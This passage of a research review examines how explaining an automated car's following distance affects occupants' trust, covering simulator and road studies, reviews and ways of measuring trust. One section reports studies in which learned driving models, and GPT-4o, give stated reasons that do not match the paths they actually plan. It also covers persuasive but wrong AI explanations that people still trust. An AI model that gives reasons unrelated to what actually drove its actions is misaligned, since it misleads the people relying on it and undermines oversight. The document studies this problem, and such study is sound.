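| Accidents per drive | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Trust rose with both systems and ended at almost the same level. Khastgir and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, but a system that handles one hazard in five deserves much less trust than one that handles four in five. Their definition of trust may explain the result. They asked whether the system did what it was supposed to do "as advertised", and a weak system that fails as described meets that standard.

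The information may not have caused the whole rise in trust. All 21 people with the weak system rated their trust after a crash ended their first drive. Most of them avoided a crash on the second drive, which would probably raise trust by itself, and they had already met some of the hazards. The control group does not settle this, because its members changed systems between drives. Needless stops may also have increased partly because a drive that doesn't end in a crash leaves more time to press the button.

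Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports a better controlled test, which Beggiato and Krems also published in 2013. In a simulator, 51 drivers used the same ACC on a 56 km motorway route three times within six weeks. Beforehand, one group read a correct description of the ACC, a second read one that left out the system's problems, and a third read one that included problems that never occurred.

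Trust and acceptance rose steadily in the correctly informed group. They also rose in the group that had read about imaginary problems, though from a lower level. They fell from drive to drive in the group given the idealised description, and did not recover. All three groups used the same ACC, so the decline came from the mismatch between the description and the experience.

Beggiato also measured how often drivers worked on a visual task while the ACC was on. Correctly informed drivers worked on it less when a situation might exceed the system's limits. Drivers given the idealised description learned to do this only after experiencing the problem. Problems that people had read about but never experienced tended to fade from their understanding of the system, and the same happened in a later road study.

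The description "the car keeps the gap you choose" in an owner's manual would be idealised if a road operator could also change the gap. These results suggest that the owner would trust the car less with each unexplained change. Adding a sentence to the manual about gaps set by the operator would take little effort and might prevent this decline, and daily use would keep reminding the owner that such changes happen. Owners are more likely to forget rarer problems, such as an outdated traffic report, so the car would have to give a reminder when they matter.

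Knowing about a fault in advance may also reduce the loss of trust it causes. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) cites earlier studies in which transparency reduced the loss of trust caused by an unreliable system. It also cites one in which more information led to the best performance when an assistant was reliable and the worst when it was not, apparently because people became complacent. Extra information can therefore keep trust up after a fault without making people better at dealing with it.

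### Whether the displayed reason is the real one

An explanation is *faithful* if the reason it gives is the one that caused the action. Suppose the software calculates one target gap for rain and another for a queue, and applies the larger. If the targets are 2.0 s for rain and 1.8 s for the queue, the car keeps a 2.0 s gap. The explanation "Queue ahead" is then true but not faithful, because the gap would be just as long without the queue.

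With a fixed rule, an engineer can check this by removing one input and repeating the calculation. Removing the queue leaves the gap at 2.0 s, while removing the rain shortens it to 1.8 s, so the message should mention rain. If rain and the queue each require a 2.0 s gap, removing either one changes nothing, and the message should mention both. If the software starts at 1.2 s and adds 0.5 s for rain and 0.3 s for a queue, both are partial causes, and the amounts added show how much each contributed.

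The driving strategy matrix described by Kesting and colleagues would be easy to explain faithfully, because the display only has to name the traffic state that the software looked up. But the explanation can still be false if that state is wrong. With an outdated traffic feed, for example, the display could show "queue ahead" when there is no queue, even though it correctly reports the state the software looked up.

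When a command comes from outside the car, the car may be unable to give the reason for its following distance, even if every step follows a rule. If a road operator broadcasts only a speed and a gap, the car can accurately display "gap set by road operator" but has no information about why. Adding "queue ahead" because queues are the usual cause would be a guess. The operator would have to send the reason with the speed and gap.

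The software behind the Oxford rides could produce explanations that didn't match the cause of the car's action. Omeiza and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict the car's action. If the prediction was right, the software traced the tests that led to it and turned the most influential ones into a sentence. If the prediction was wrong, separate rules picked a reason from the simulator's data. The researchers then edited the messages. Tracing the tests shows how the tree reached its prediction, but it explains the car's action only if the car acts on the same inputs. The separate rules produce a sensible reason without tracing any decision.

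### Reasons from learned driving models

Some learned driving models write out reasoning that seems to explain the path they then plan. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether this text affects the path in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. They used about 50,000 examples of human driving to train models that take in images and text, then scored the models' plans for the next three seconds.

| Version of the model | Score out of 100 |
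|---|---|
| Writes its reasoning, then plans | 92.56 |
| Plans without writing any reasoning | 92.58 |
| Plans without reasoning or camera images | 92.92 |
| Writes its reasoning, but researchers swap in a contradictory decision | 92.39 |
| Writes its reasoning, but gets no data on its own motion or route | 54.56 |

The path depended heavily on the car's recent motion and hardly at all on the text. In another test, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion. In every case they inspected, the model gave correct reasons for turning one way and then planned to turn the other. Additional training that rewarded good plans did not fix the problem, and GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, showed a similar mismatch between its reasons and its plans.

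The training data may be part of the cause. GPT-4.1 wrote the example reasons after being given the path a human driver had taken, and nobody had recorded why the driver took it. The models therefore learned from plausible after-the-fact justifications.

The experiment's three-second time span limits what it can show about following distance. A car's motion usually changes little in that time, so a model can score well without much reasoning. A car that gradually slows by 1 metre a second over the three seconds would end up only about 1.5 m behind where it would otherwise have been, and the models' final position was typically off by 1.0 m. Reasoning might matter more in a plan that covers a minute and a queue 2 km away. Newer models may also behave differently.

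A carmaker should not assume, without testing, that a learned model's text gives the real reason for the car's following distance. It could test this by simulating the same scene with a wet road and a dry one. If the text changes from "wet road" to "clear road" but the gap stays at 2.0 s, the wet road was not the reason for the gap.

Occupants are unlikely to notice when an explanation is wrong. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), more than 200 people judged AI answers on subjects such as medicine and business. They trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right ones. The most convincing explanations sounded like an expert's, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone, and people were most vulnerable on harder tasks. "Queue 2.1 km ahead, reported by 14 vehicles" has much the same style, and an occupant cannot check it at that moment.

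### The queue that never appears

An occupant who has read "queue ahead" and then finds the traffic moving freely can't tell whether the report was false or the queue has cleared. Kaufman's viewers could see each error immediately, so one missing queue will probably reduce comfort by less than the 1.1 points that a wrong reason did in that study. Several missing queues in a row would be harder to excuse. Fan and colleagues found that trust gradually eroded when people repeatedly noticed misleading explanations, and recovered over a run of sound ones.

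If a car explained its following distance twenty times in an hour, one false message would match the 5% error rate that passengers in Omeiza's study tolerated, and ten would match the 50% rate that made them anxious. The comparison is rough, because mistaking a car for a van is a smaller error than reporting a queue that isn't there.

A follow-up message such as "queue has cleared" could justify the car's earlier message about a queue, provided that there was one. If the car displays it whenever the road turns out to be empty, it will sometimes give a second false explanation after the first. "No queue found, returning to normal distance" would be accurate whether or not there had been a queue, although it might lower trust.

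### Trivial and repeated reasons

An explanation can also be true but give the occupant almost no information. "Keeping more distance, traffic ahead" would be correct on most motorways at most times. Some passengers called Omeiza's similarly vague messages unintelligible or vague, yet they felt as safe with them as with precise messages that were nearly always right. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations, which are phrased as reasons but contain no useful information, had effects similar to real ones.

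The direct test outlined earlier should therefore include a fourth group that reads "keeping more distance, traffic ahead". If this raises acceptance as much as "queue ahead", people are responding to being given a reason rather than to its content. Carmakers could then raise acceptance with messages that don't help people judge the car.

No study here measured how people react to hearing the same message twenty times in an hour. The closest evidence comes from Omeiza's passengers, who heard a message about every 12 seconds on the precise rides, or roughly 300 an hour. Only 9 of the 117 ride reports described the messages as repetitive, which is mildly encouraging for a rate of twenty an hour. But each ride lasted less than six minutes and the messages covered different events, so the comments don't show how an occupant would react to hearing "keeping more distance, queue ahead" for the twentieth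 time on her way to work.

One remedy is to give the reason only when the occupant asks for it. Taylor and colleagues tested this with 30 drivers in a simulated level 3 car. One voice assistant gave the what-information and the why-information together, while the other gave the what-information first and the reason only on request. Drivers found the second assistant more natural and felt it responded faster. It is unclear whether they would keep asking for reasons after several weeks, and an occupant who never asks hears only "keeping more distance".

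A car could also explain a gap change only when the reason differs from the last one given. If twenty gap changes in an hour come from three traffic jams, the car could give three spoken messages and mark the other seventeen changes with a small symbol. This would especially suit supervising drivers, because if they hear routine information every few minutes, they may have stopped listening by the time they need to take over.

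## Evidence from real roads and from cars in use

Field studies include the time pressure, cut-ins and danger that simulators mostly leave out, so they are a better guide to which following distances people will tolerate. But they do not directly test whether explaining the distance builds trust. Researchers who recorded following distances on the road did not explain them to the drivers, and those who tested displays did not have the car change its distance on command.

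### Commuters who chose 0.6 seconds

In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues lent 16 commuters in the San Francisco Bay Area a car with factory ACC, which offered gaps of 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 s. After commuting in it for about a week and a half, the drivers each made about four commutes in a CACC car with gaps of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 s. A researcher rode with them, and another team member drove the car in front, because the CACC could follow only that car.

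The average time-gap setting fell from 1.54 s with ACC to 0.71 s with CACC. Men kept the CACC at 0.6 s 81% of the time, while women spread their time more evenly and used 0.7 s most. The table compares how long the drivers used each setting with how comfortable they said it was. The comfort ratings come from the 14 drivers who completed both questionnaires.

| System and gap | Comfort (1 to 7) | Share of time in use |
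|---|---|---|
| ACC, 2.2 s | 5.86 | 31% |
| ACC, 1.6 s | 5.93 | under 20% |
| ACC, 1.1 s | 4.79 | over 50% |
| CACC, 1.1 s | 5.64 | 19%, together with 0.9 s |
| CACC, 0.9 s | 5.64 | see above |
| CACC, 0.7 s | 5.29 | 26% |
| CACC, 0.6 s | 5.00 | 55% |

In both systems, drivers spent the most time at the gap with the lowest comfort rating. The differences in comfort are small compared with the spread of the answers, and Nowakowski and colleagues do not regard any CACC gap as clearly the least comfortable. But nobody could have predicted from these ratings that drivers would use the 0.6 s gap most. Opinions of that gap varied the most, so its average rating probably combines drivers who liked it with others who avoided it.

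The 1.1 s gap scored 4.79 when it was the shortest ACC setting and 5.64 when it was the longest CACC setting. Practice and the CACC's quicker response may each explain some of the difference. People may also have judged the gap against the other available settings, much as TNO's participants settled on different gaps depending on where they started.

For 15 of the 16 drivers, the most-used CACC gap was 0.6 or 0.7 s. For 14 drivers, the most-used CACC gap was shorter than the gap they most often kept when driving manually, and for the other two it was the same. Nine drivers could not have matched their manual gap because it was longer than the CACC's maximum of 1.1 s, but eight of them still chose gaps well below that maximum.

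This is hard to reconcile with the pilot at Purdue University, which suggested that people become uncomfortable once a gap is 5 to 9% shorter than their own. A Californian who kept a 1.6 s gap by hand and chose 0.6 s had shortened the gap by more than 60%. The Purdue students had to accept the simulated car's gap, while the commuters could lengthen theirs by pressing a button. The commuters had also practised, and they may have trusted the radio link. The trial doesn't separate these influences, so it doesn't show how people would react if a controller imposed the same 0.6 s gap.

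If another car cut in, the CACC lost the car it was following and the commuters had to switch it off. Nowakowski and colleagues suggest that some drivers may have chosen short gaps to prevent this, and that the researcher in the car may also have influenced their choice.

Some complaints were about how the car held the gap, not how long the gap was. Several of the early drivers said the car kept speeding up and backing off at the 0.6 s gap, and one said she preferred longer gaps only because the ride was smoother. The team made the control gentler for the last eight drivers. These drivers' choice of gap did not differ significantly from that of the first eight, though with groups this small only a large difference would have been detectable. Explaining why the car follows closely would not have addressed this complaint.

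Based on the manual drives, Nowakowski and colleagues suspect that people tolerate a short gap more readily when they expect it to be brief. When a car cuts in, for instance, a driver may prefer following closely for a few seconds to braking. They did not test this idea. If it is right, telling occupants how long the car will follow closely, with a message such as "closing up for one minute", might improve their comfort more than telling them why.

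### A default that most drivers leave alone

Both Californian systems started at their longest gap whenever a driver turned them on. Over 80% of the first CACC activations of a trip therefore began at 1.1 s, but only about 30% ended there. In roughly half of these activations, the driver rejected the default within minutes, without being given any explanation for it. Drivers took longer to move away from the ACC default. They spent 52% of their first commute at that default, 2.2 s, and did not use the 1.1 s setting more than the others until their third commute.

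Ordinary owners seem much less inclined to change the gap. Rich and Nielsen (2020), in *How adaptive cruise control systems may increase congestion*, report a survey of 828 Danish ACC users. Between 10 and 34% had changed the standard settings, apparently depending on the setting. About 22% had changed the gap, 11% to a shorter one and 10% to a longer one. The rest kept the manufacturer's setting.

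The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the Californian researchers encouraged their volunteers to try every ACC setting, and the volunteers knew someone was recording their choices. The Danish users had no reason to experiment beyond their own curiosity.

Drivers who leave the default following distance unchanged are using a gap that someone else chose. Rich and Nielsen read the manuals of 16 manufacturers and found that most systems offered three or five settings. The shortest averaged slightly over 1 s and the longest slightly under 3 s. Some manufacturers made the longest setting the default, and others chose a middle one. From the manuals and the survey, they estimate that the average gap in use was about 1.9 s.

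Among the drivers who had not changed the settings, 44% said that ACC kept a longer distance than they did, so about a third of all the drivers surveyed (0.78 × 0.44 = 0.34) had accepted a gap that they believed was longer than their own. Among those who had changed the settings, 77% said that ACC kept a longer distance. Some drivers may have changed the gap because they noticed the difference, or changing the gap may have made them pay more attention to it.

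This does not establish approval, because some owners may never have found the setting and others may have thought it too minor to bother with. Unlike a controller's command, a default is also there from the first day and does not change during a drive. Someone who tolerates a constant 1.9 s gap might still object to a car that moves from 1.2 to 1.9 s for no visible reason. The survey therefore gives a rather optimistic picture of how people would respond to unexplained commands.

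Defaults also complicate the wording of an explanation. Suppose a road operator broadcasts a target gap of 2.0 s. A car with a default of 1.5 s drops back, and one with a default of 2.5 s closes up, unless the rules let it keep the longer gap. The message "Keeping more distance" would be true only in the first car. An operator could send the reason to every car, but each car's own software would have to describe the action, because the description depends on what the car was doing before.

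Rich and Nielsen suggest that manufacturers choose cautious defaults partly because of liability. If so, a full explanation of the default following distance would have to mention the manufacturer's interests as well as the driver's. Lee and See's account of purpose implies that owners might trust that explanation less than "for your safety" at first, but would have less to be disappointed by later.

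It is uncertain how much the defaults reduce road capacity for other drivers. Rich and Nielsen estimate that the M3 motorway near Copenhagen would carry 15 to 30% fewer cars in the morning peak if everyone kept a 1.9 s gap. But drivers there already kept an average gap of 1.8 s, at an average speed of 77 km/h. By the capacity formula given earlier, lengthening that gap to 1.9 s reduces capacity by about 5%. The formula gives losses close to their estimate, 14 and 28%, for starting gaps of 1.6 and 1.3 s, so they seem to have compared ACC with the closest-following traffic on the road.

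### Where drivers turn ACC off

An occupant experiences a system's commands only when the system is on. Schakel, Gorter and colleagues (2017), in *Driving characteristics and adaptive cruise control*, recorded eight experienced ACC users in their own cars on Dutch motorways for four to five weeks and analysed 48 hours of driving. In congestion (average speeds below 60 km/h), ACC was on for 58 minutes, 42 of them from one driver, and off for almost four hours. At 60 to 100 km/h, it was on for as long as it was off. Some drivers switched it off in heavy traffic, and half of the cars had a system that did not work at low speed.

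The average gap was longer with ACC than without it, at 1.15 s compared with 0.99 s in free-flowing traffic and 1.20 s compared with 0.98 s at 60 to 100 km/h. These averages cover only close following, because the researchers judged distance from video and left out gaps over 50 m, which is 1.8 s at 100 km/h.

When cars sped up or slowed down at more than 0.5 metres per second squared, the pattern reversed and the gap was shorter with ACC. Schakel and colleagues explain that a person who sees traffic slowing ahead eases off early, while ACC brakes only once the gap has shrunk. A roadside instruction to drop back before a queue would let a car with ACC respond early too. The car would then behave more as its driver would if she could see the queue, which is a good reason to tell her about it.

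Drivers also use ACC less in bad weather. In *End-users' Acceptance and Use of Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Strand, Karlsson and Nilsson (2021) report asking Volvo owners in 2013 how often they activated it in various conditions, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The 87 usable replies averaged 4.49 in light traffic, 3.67 in rain, 3.53 in queues, 3.11 in fog, 2.80 in snow and 2.69 on slippery roads. So these owners were most likely to be driving without ACC in conditions that call for a longer gap. For them, the message "keeping more distance, ice reported" might be more useful for encouraging them to leave the system on than for justifying the longer gap.

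Of the Volvo owners, 94% were very positive about ACC, and none felt unsafe handing over control to it. They also found it fairly predictable, rating it 4.07 on average, where 5 meant that it never behaved unexpectedly. The sample probably favours satisfied owners, since about four in five of the people invited did not complete the survey. Still, the results suggest that ordinary ACC can earn considerable trust without explaining each of its actions. However, ordinary ACC keeps a constant gap, and a car that varied its gap on command would be less predictable.

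The owners also seemed less worried about the drivers behind them than were the students who followed slow-speed advice in Hasan and colleagues' simulator. Of the 67 owners who said what others thought of their following distance with ACC, 34 believed the reaction was positive, 23 neutral and 10 negative. The owners were used to the system and liked it, and nobody had asked them to drive conspicuously slowly. If fear of blame fades with use, a message that reassures drivers about the traffic behind would matter mainly while they are new to the system.

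Field researchers who count overrides also need to know how often people switch the system off for other reasons. In California, an ACC activation lasted 4.2 minutes on average, or about 14 switch-offs per hour of use. Drivers stopped using it when they left the motorway or ran into slow traffic, and probably when other cars cut in. If switch-offs came at random, about 11% of half-minute gap changes would include one. At Karlsruhe, the mildest slowing led to overrides in only 4% of cases. Routine switch-offs would therefore hide the effect unless a field experiment compared switch-offs during gap changes with those on similar stretches where the gap stayed constant.

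### Displays tested in traffic

Showing drivers their time gap can be enough to change how closely they follow. *Headway feedback improves intervehicular distance* (2002) reports a field study in which drivers saw their own time gap while driving manually. The share of time they spent at gaps over 1.2 s rose from 57% to 65%. The effect was similar for younger and older drivers, in towns and on highways, and by day and night. The drivers were given no reason to keep a longer gap, though many will have known that it is safer. Displaying "2.0 s" might likewise justify the gap an automated car is set to keep to someone who recognises that figure as the usual safety recommendation.

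Passengers were harder to persuade in a trial on a German autobahn, which followed up the simulator experiment on passenger devices. Nineteen people who described themselves as fairly nervous passengers each took four rides of about half an hour in the front seat. On one ride, a light strip on the dashboard glowed green when the gap was at least 1.2 s, orange below that and red below 0.8 s. On another, passengers could also press a button to turn the green lights orange. A third ride had lights showing that the driver was paying attention, and the fourth had no device. The driver mostly used ACC set to a 1.2 s gap, so the distance strip stayed green almost throughout.

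The researchers grouped situations by how uncomfortable each passenger had found them on the ride without a device. In the worst group, average discomfort on a scale from 0 to 15 fell from 13.7 to 9.1 with the distance strip, but the fall was not statistically significant. In situations that had caused no discomfort, it rose from 0 to 1.2. Much of this could have happened without the strip, because an unusually high rating on one ride tends to be followed by a lower one on the next, and a rating of 0 can only stay the same or rise.

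Averaging over all the situations avoids this problem. Average discomfort, calculated from the published group averages, was 4.8 without a device, 4.8 with the distance strip, 5.0 with the strip and the button, and 4.3 with the attention lights. So the green light had no overall effect on how passengers felt in the moment. Yet the final ranking alone would have suggested that the devices worked, because 18 of the 19 passengers ranked a ride with one of them as the most comfortable. About a third also called the distance strip very or extremely helpful.

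Some passengers objected that the strip stayed green when the car was already too close for them. They disagreed with the display's threshold for "too close", so a clearer display would not have changed their minds. Most of the situations involved lane changes, overtaking or slip roads, where passengers worry about more than the distance to the car ahead, so the trial is weak evidence about steady following. It also did not test giving passengers a reason for the car's following distance.

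### Pictures of what the car can see

Passengers in an automated vehicle may want to know whether it has detected the traffic before they ask why it is responding in a certain way. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested this on the road in *What and When to Explain?*, using real vehicles and mixed-reality displays. They compared pictures of what the vehicle perceived, pictures of what it was attending to, and both together, shown either all the time or only in risky situations.

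Showing passengers what the vehicle perceived improved trust, perceived safety, usability and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental load, even though the pictures did not explain why the vehicle acted as it did. This challenges the idea that people need a reason. If a car is dropping back for a merging vehicle, an outline around that vehicle may be enough explanation for a passenger.

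The result is less helpful when the cause is out of sight, such as a queue 2 km ahead. A display of what the sensors detect cannot include the queue, and it may make matters worse by showing an empty road while the car slows. The car would have to add information from beyond its sensors, such as a symbol for the queue on a map.

Kim and colleagues also found that the estimated traffic risk could determine when to explain, particularly if passengers are overloaded with information. That rule would suit a car closing to a 0.6 s gap. It would probably suppress the explanation when a car lengthens its gap on a clear road, because the risk is low and falling, yet this is when the occupant has the least idea why the car is acting. *TimelyTale*, by Kim, Hwang and colleagues, examines passengers' own demand for explanations, which may be a better trigger than risk for explaining such changes.

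In *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026) describe a study in which 36 people rode an automated shuttle for about eight minutes in real traffic, in a 30 km/h zone. Half saw a visualisation of the shuttle's driving data. They reported a stronger sense of control, more enjoyment and greater ease of use than the other half, but the two groups did not differ significantly in trust, perceived safety or transparency.

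With 18 people in each group, the study was likely to detect a difference in trust only if it was large, about one standard deviation. German law also required a safety operator on board, so passengers may have trusted that person instead. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the visualisation helped people understand the shuttle's actions, but the transparency ratings do not support this. Passengers felt more in control although they had no more actual control than before, so information may relieve some of the helplessness that Ittner and colleagues describe in passengers, even if it leaves trust unchanged.

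In a later study with 14 shuttle passengers, Schneider and colleagues compared a display showing the speed and a picture from the laser sensors with one showing a map and an indicator that the shuttle was driving itself. To the researchers' surprise, passengers found the interaction more understandable with the sensor picture and rated the whole ride higher. This agrees with the finding from Kim's road test, but technical faults may have been more common in the group with the map, so the displays may not fully explain the difference.

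The same project produced a method that could help study following distance. In a self-driving car on city streets, 32 passengers wore a breathing belt and rated events on a tablet as they happened. Breathing peaks clustered at junctions and at a lane change close to the kerb, and ratings clustered at similar places shortly afterwards. The belt might also show whether passengers react when the car starts to drop back to a commanded gap, before any question draws their attention to it. If most don't react, a message may only alert them to something they would have missed.

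### After the first five drives

People get used to ACC quickly. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 drivers new to the system read the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times within two months. Trust, acceptance and learning rose until the fifth drive, after 185 km or three and a half hours at the wheel, then settled at a fairly high level and did not decline.

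The improvement followed a power law, in which early practice has much more effect than later practice. Suppose, for example, that the gap between current and final trust is proportional to 1/*n* after *n* drives. Compared with its size after the first drive, the gap would be half as large after two drives, a fifth as large after five and a tenth as large after ten. Such a curve never becomes completely flat, so "settled" means that further changes were too small to matter.

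In almost every experiment on explanations in the earlier sections, participants spent less than three and a half hours with the car, so the experiments measured how explanations affect trust while it is still forming. An explanation may raise trust on the first drive by telling people early what they would have learned from experience. If so, people who hear explanations and people who don't would eventually trust the car equally, and the benefit of explaining would last about a week for a regular commuter.

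There is reason to expect some of the benefit to last. Beggiato's drivers were learning a system that behaved the same way each time, on a route they came to know. Commands for a queue, a merge or a patch of ice are less regular, and some may occur only a few times a year. In three and a half hours, a driver would learn that the car sometimes drops back, but not how to tell one cause from another. She could come to trust the car in general and still cancel the longer gap when the road is icy.

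The manual would not help her much, because these drivers, like those in Beggiato's simulator study, tended to forget limitations they never encountered. Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodic reminders, and a message about ice would serve as one. Drivers would soon learn nothing new from a message about the daily queue at the same junction.

A longer field test could settle this. Researchers could lend commuters an automated car for six weeks. The car would tell half of them why it was changing its following distance and tell the other half only that it was changing it. Researchers would then compare trust, and how often people switched the automation off, in the first and last weeks. If the groups differ at first and then converge for frequent causes but not for rare ones, the car could stop explaining frequent causes, such as queues, after a few drives and continue explaining rare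 ones, such as ice.

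## What reviews and pooled analyses show, and how well trust was measured

Until someone runs a longer field test, combining the existing experiments is the best way to estimate how much explanations change trust on average. Reviewers who did this found that explanations tend to raise trust a little. But the reviews share many of the same experiments, most of them small, and the ways researchers measured trust could have hidden an effect or produced a false one.

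### Reviews of explanations in automated vehicles

Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, reviewed 25 papers from 2015 to early 2023 to see what designers of self-steering ships could learn from cars. Fourteen of the papers measured trust directly. Five found that explanations raised trust significantly, and two found that the increase depended on when the explanation came or how risky the situation seemed. Six found an increase that was not statistically significant, and one found no effect.

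Ranjan and colleagues add that no study found a decrease in trust, but this depends on how they classified the experiment by Ha and colleagues. They counted it as an increase, although participants who saw the situation as risky trusted the car less when it gave a reason.

Some of the other studies are little help in judging occupants' trust. Faas and colleagues had pedestrians test a display on the outside of a vehicle. Lundberg and colleagues surveyed people about software that detects intrusions into a car's systems, without giving them even a simulated ride. Ranjan's team lists an experiment by Wintersberger and colleagues as finding no significant effect, but supports this with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the questions in a scale agree with one another. It can't show whether an explanation changed the answers.

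The result for understanding looks stronger, because understanding rose in all six studies that measured it. But in five of them, the researchers wrote their own questions instead of using an established scale. The evidence on anxiety is weaker than the review's text suggests. The text reports a significant decrease in four of five studies, but the table shows only one significant decrease.

*Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a review from the Queensland University of Technology, covers 59 articles from a search spanning 2000 to April 2024. It concludes that explanations work better when they clarify the car's reasoning than when they only describe its actions. It recommends explaining before the car acts, though the best timing needs more study. It also recommends using a display alone unless speech adds something distinct, and testing explanations on real roads.

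These conclusions favour including "queue ahead" in a message about a longer gap, but they don't settle whether the car should also state the action.

### Why the two reviews are not independent

Both reviews favour early explanations that give reasons, but their findings are not independent. The Queensland search covers the Finnish team's entire period, and both teams searched Scopus and Web of Science. The reviews probably share many papers, including the much-cited experiments by Koo, Körber, Du, Ha and their colleagues.

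Each conclusion also rests on few experiments. In the review by Ranjan and colleagues, the preference for reasons over descriptions of actions is based on three studies, one of which favoured combining the two. Only four studies compared explanations given before an event with those given afterwards. Lionel Robert and X. Jessie Yang co-wrote at least three of the four, so the case for explaining early depends heavily on one research group, and a weakness in its methods could affect several results at once. One of the four studies had eight participants and no significance test, and another, the 2019 experiment by Du and colleagues, used different events for each timing.

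### The average across all AI systems

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies of many kinds of AI system, chosen from 1,305 search results. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Explainability accounted for about 4% of the variance in trust. In an experiment with two equal groups, this correlation would correspond to a difference in average trust of 0.4 standard deviations.

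The spread of results matters more than the average to someone designing a message about following distance. About 78% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. Given the published variance of 0.009, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.37, so an explanation in a new setting could have almost no effect or nearly twice the average effect.

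The published figures also imply about 35,000 participants in total, an average of nearly 400 per study, whereas the median in the Finnish review was 40. Studies that large are more likely to be surveys than simulator experiments. People who like a system may rate it as both easier to understand and more trustworthy, so a correlation in a survey does not show that explaining a system makes people trust it.

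Atf and Lewis report that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews, and it is unclear how these studies produced correlations. They call the average correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by their own cut-offs.

For comparison, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) reported an average correlation of 0.34 across all the influences on trust that its authors could find. The two analyses cover different studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that explainability is one of the weaker influences. In Kim's merging experiment, too, the interface affected trust much less than the size of the gap did.

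### Whether a human voice does the work

Many of the explanations in these experiments came in a human voice, so people may have responded to the car's apparent friendliness rather than the reason it gave. *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?*, a meta-analysis of 66 articles with 5,903 participants, found that human-like interfaces raised trust by only 0.04 standard deviations compared with other interfaces, which was not statistically significant. Friendliness in general is therefore unlikely to account for the benefits that researchers attribute to explanations.

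That average combines opposite results. Human-like sound, such as a voice, raised trust by 0.30 standard deviations, while human-like visual features lowered it by 0.48. In experiments that compare a spoken reason with silence, such as Hock's and Du's, some of the benefit may come from the voice.

Jin's video experiment avoids this problem because the car spoke in every version. Adding a neutral reason still lowered perceived risk by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is better evidence that reasons themselves matter.

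### What questionnaires, overrides and glances can miss

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, identified thirty ways of measuring trust. Researchers most often write their own questions, typically a single one asking how much a person trusts the system. The established scale they cite most is a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues. Because it is long, they usually give it only after a block of trials or at the end. One score would then cover a drive with perhaps a dozen gap changes, and could not show whether trust fell when the car dropped back and recovered after a message. People may also misremember how they felt, and *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists this recall bias among the weaknesses of questionnaires.

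A single question during the drive can detect a brief change in trust, but because the measurement rests on one question, an ambiguous word can distort it. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, recommend using single questions only when there is no alternative, and advise researchers to check the findings in follow-up studies. Asking during the drive may also alert occupants to a change in following distance they had not noticed. Kohn and colleagues describe a less intrusive method, in which people indicate only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since their last answer.

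Some questionnaires produce separate scores for trust and distrust. Walker and colleagues argue that trust and distrust are probably two ends of one scale, and that they look separate because people respond differently to positively and negatively worded questions. If so, the higher trust and lower distrust found with the interface at Karlsruhe are a single finding.

Studies disagree about how closely overrides and other behaviour reflect trust. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some research in which trust ratings closely matched behaviour and some in which they did not. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that workload, risk and the automation's performance all affect whether people use it. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can both decide to rely on a system while trusting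 it to very different degrees.

Self-confidence also affects whether people override automation, and researchers can measure it alongside trust. Kohn and colleagues describe a pair of questions by Lee and Moray, one about trust in the automation and the other about confidence in doing the task oneself. With both answers, researchers could distinguish a driver who overrides the car because she distrusts it from one who trusts it but trusts her own judgment of following distance more.

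Researchers cannot measure passengers' trust by how often they override the car if they have no way to intervene. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes that researchers may have no behaviour to observe when people do not interact with a system. Eye tracking can provide some. Walker and colleagues cite an experiment by Hergeth and colleagues in which reported trust was strongly related to how often people checked on the automation. In an experiment that Ranjan's team reviewed, people watched the road less and did better at a second task when the car explained the situation.

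Glances are harder to interpret when the explanation is about something ahead. A message such as "Queue ahead" may prompt a trusting occupant to look for the queue, and a written message draws the eyes to the display whether or not the reader believes it. Researchers would need to record glances at the road and at the display separately, and keep recording after the message disappears.

All these measures also require some risk. Kohn and colleagues argue that trust means little when nothing can go wrong, and a simulator poses no danger of a crash injury. Hock's payments gave participants money to lose, which is better than no risk but unlike the physical danger of sitting 18 m behind a lorry at 110 km/h.

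### Who took part and what they could guess

Most experiments end before trust has had time to stabilize. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) ran a longer study, *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, in which fifty participants watched real driving videos twice a day for three days. Overlays showed what the car had detected and its predictions of whether pedestrians would cross, including its mistakes. Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days.

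Familiarity alone could explain the rise in trust, because the videos showed the overlays every day. But longer exposure doesn't always raise trust. Jansen and colleagues cite a simulator study in which trust stayed stable over five days.

Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the variety of situations a driver has met, not by hours or kilometres. By that standard, ten commutes past the same queue count as less experience than two drives that include rain, a merging car and a false report of a queue. A field test of explanations should therefore record which situations each driver has met.

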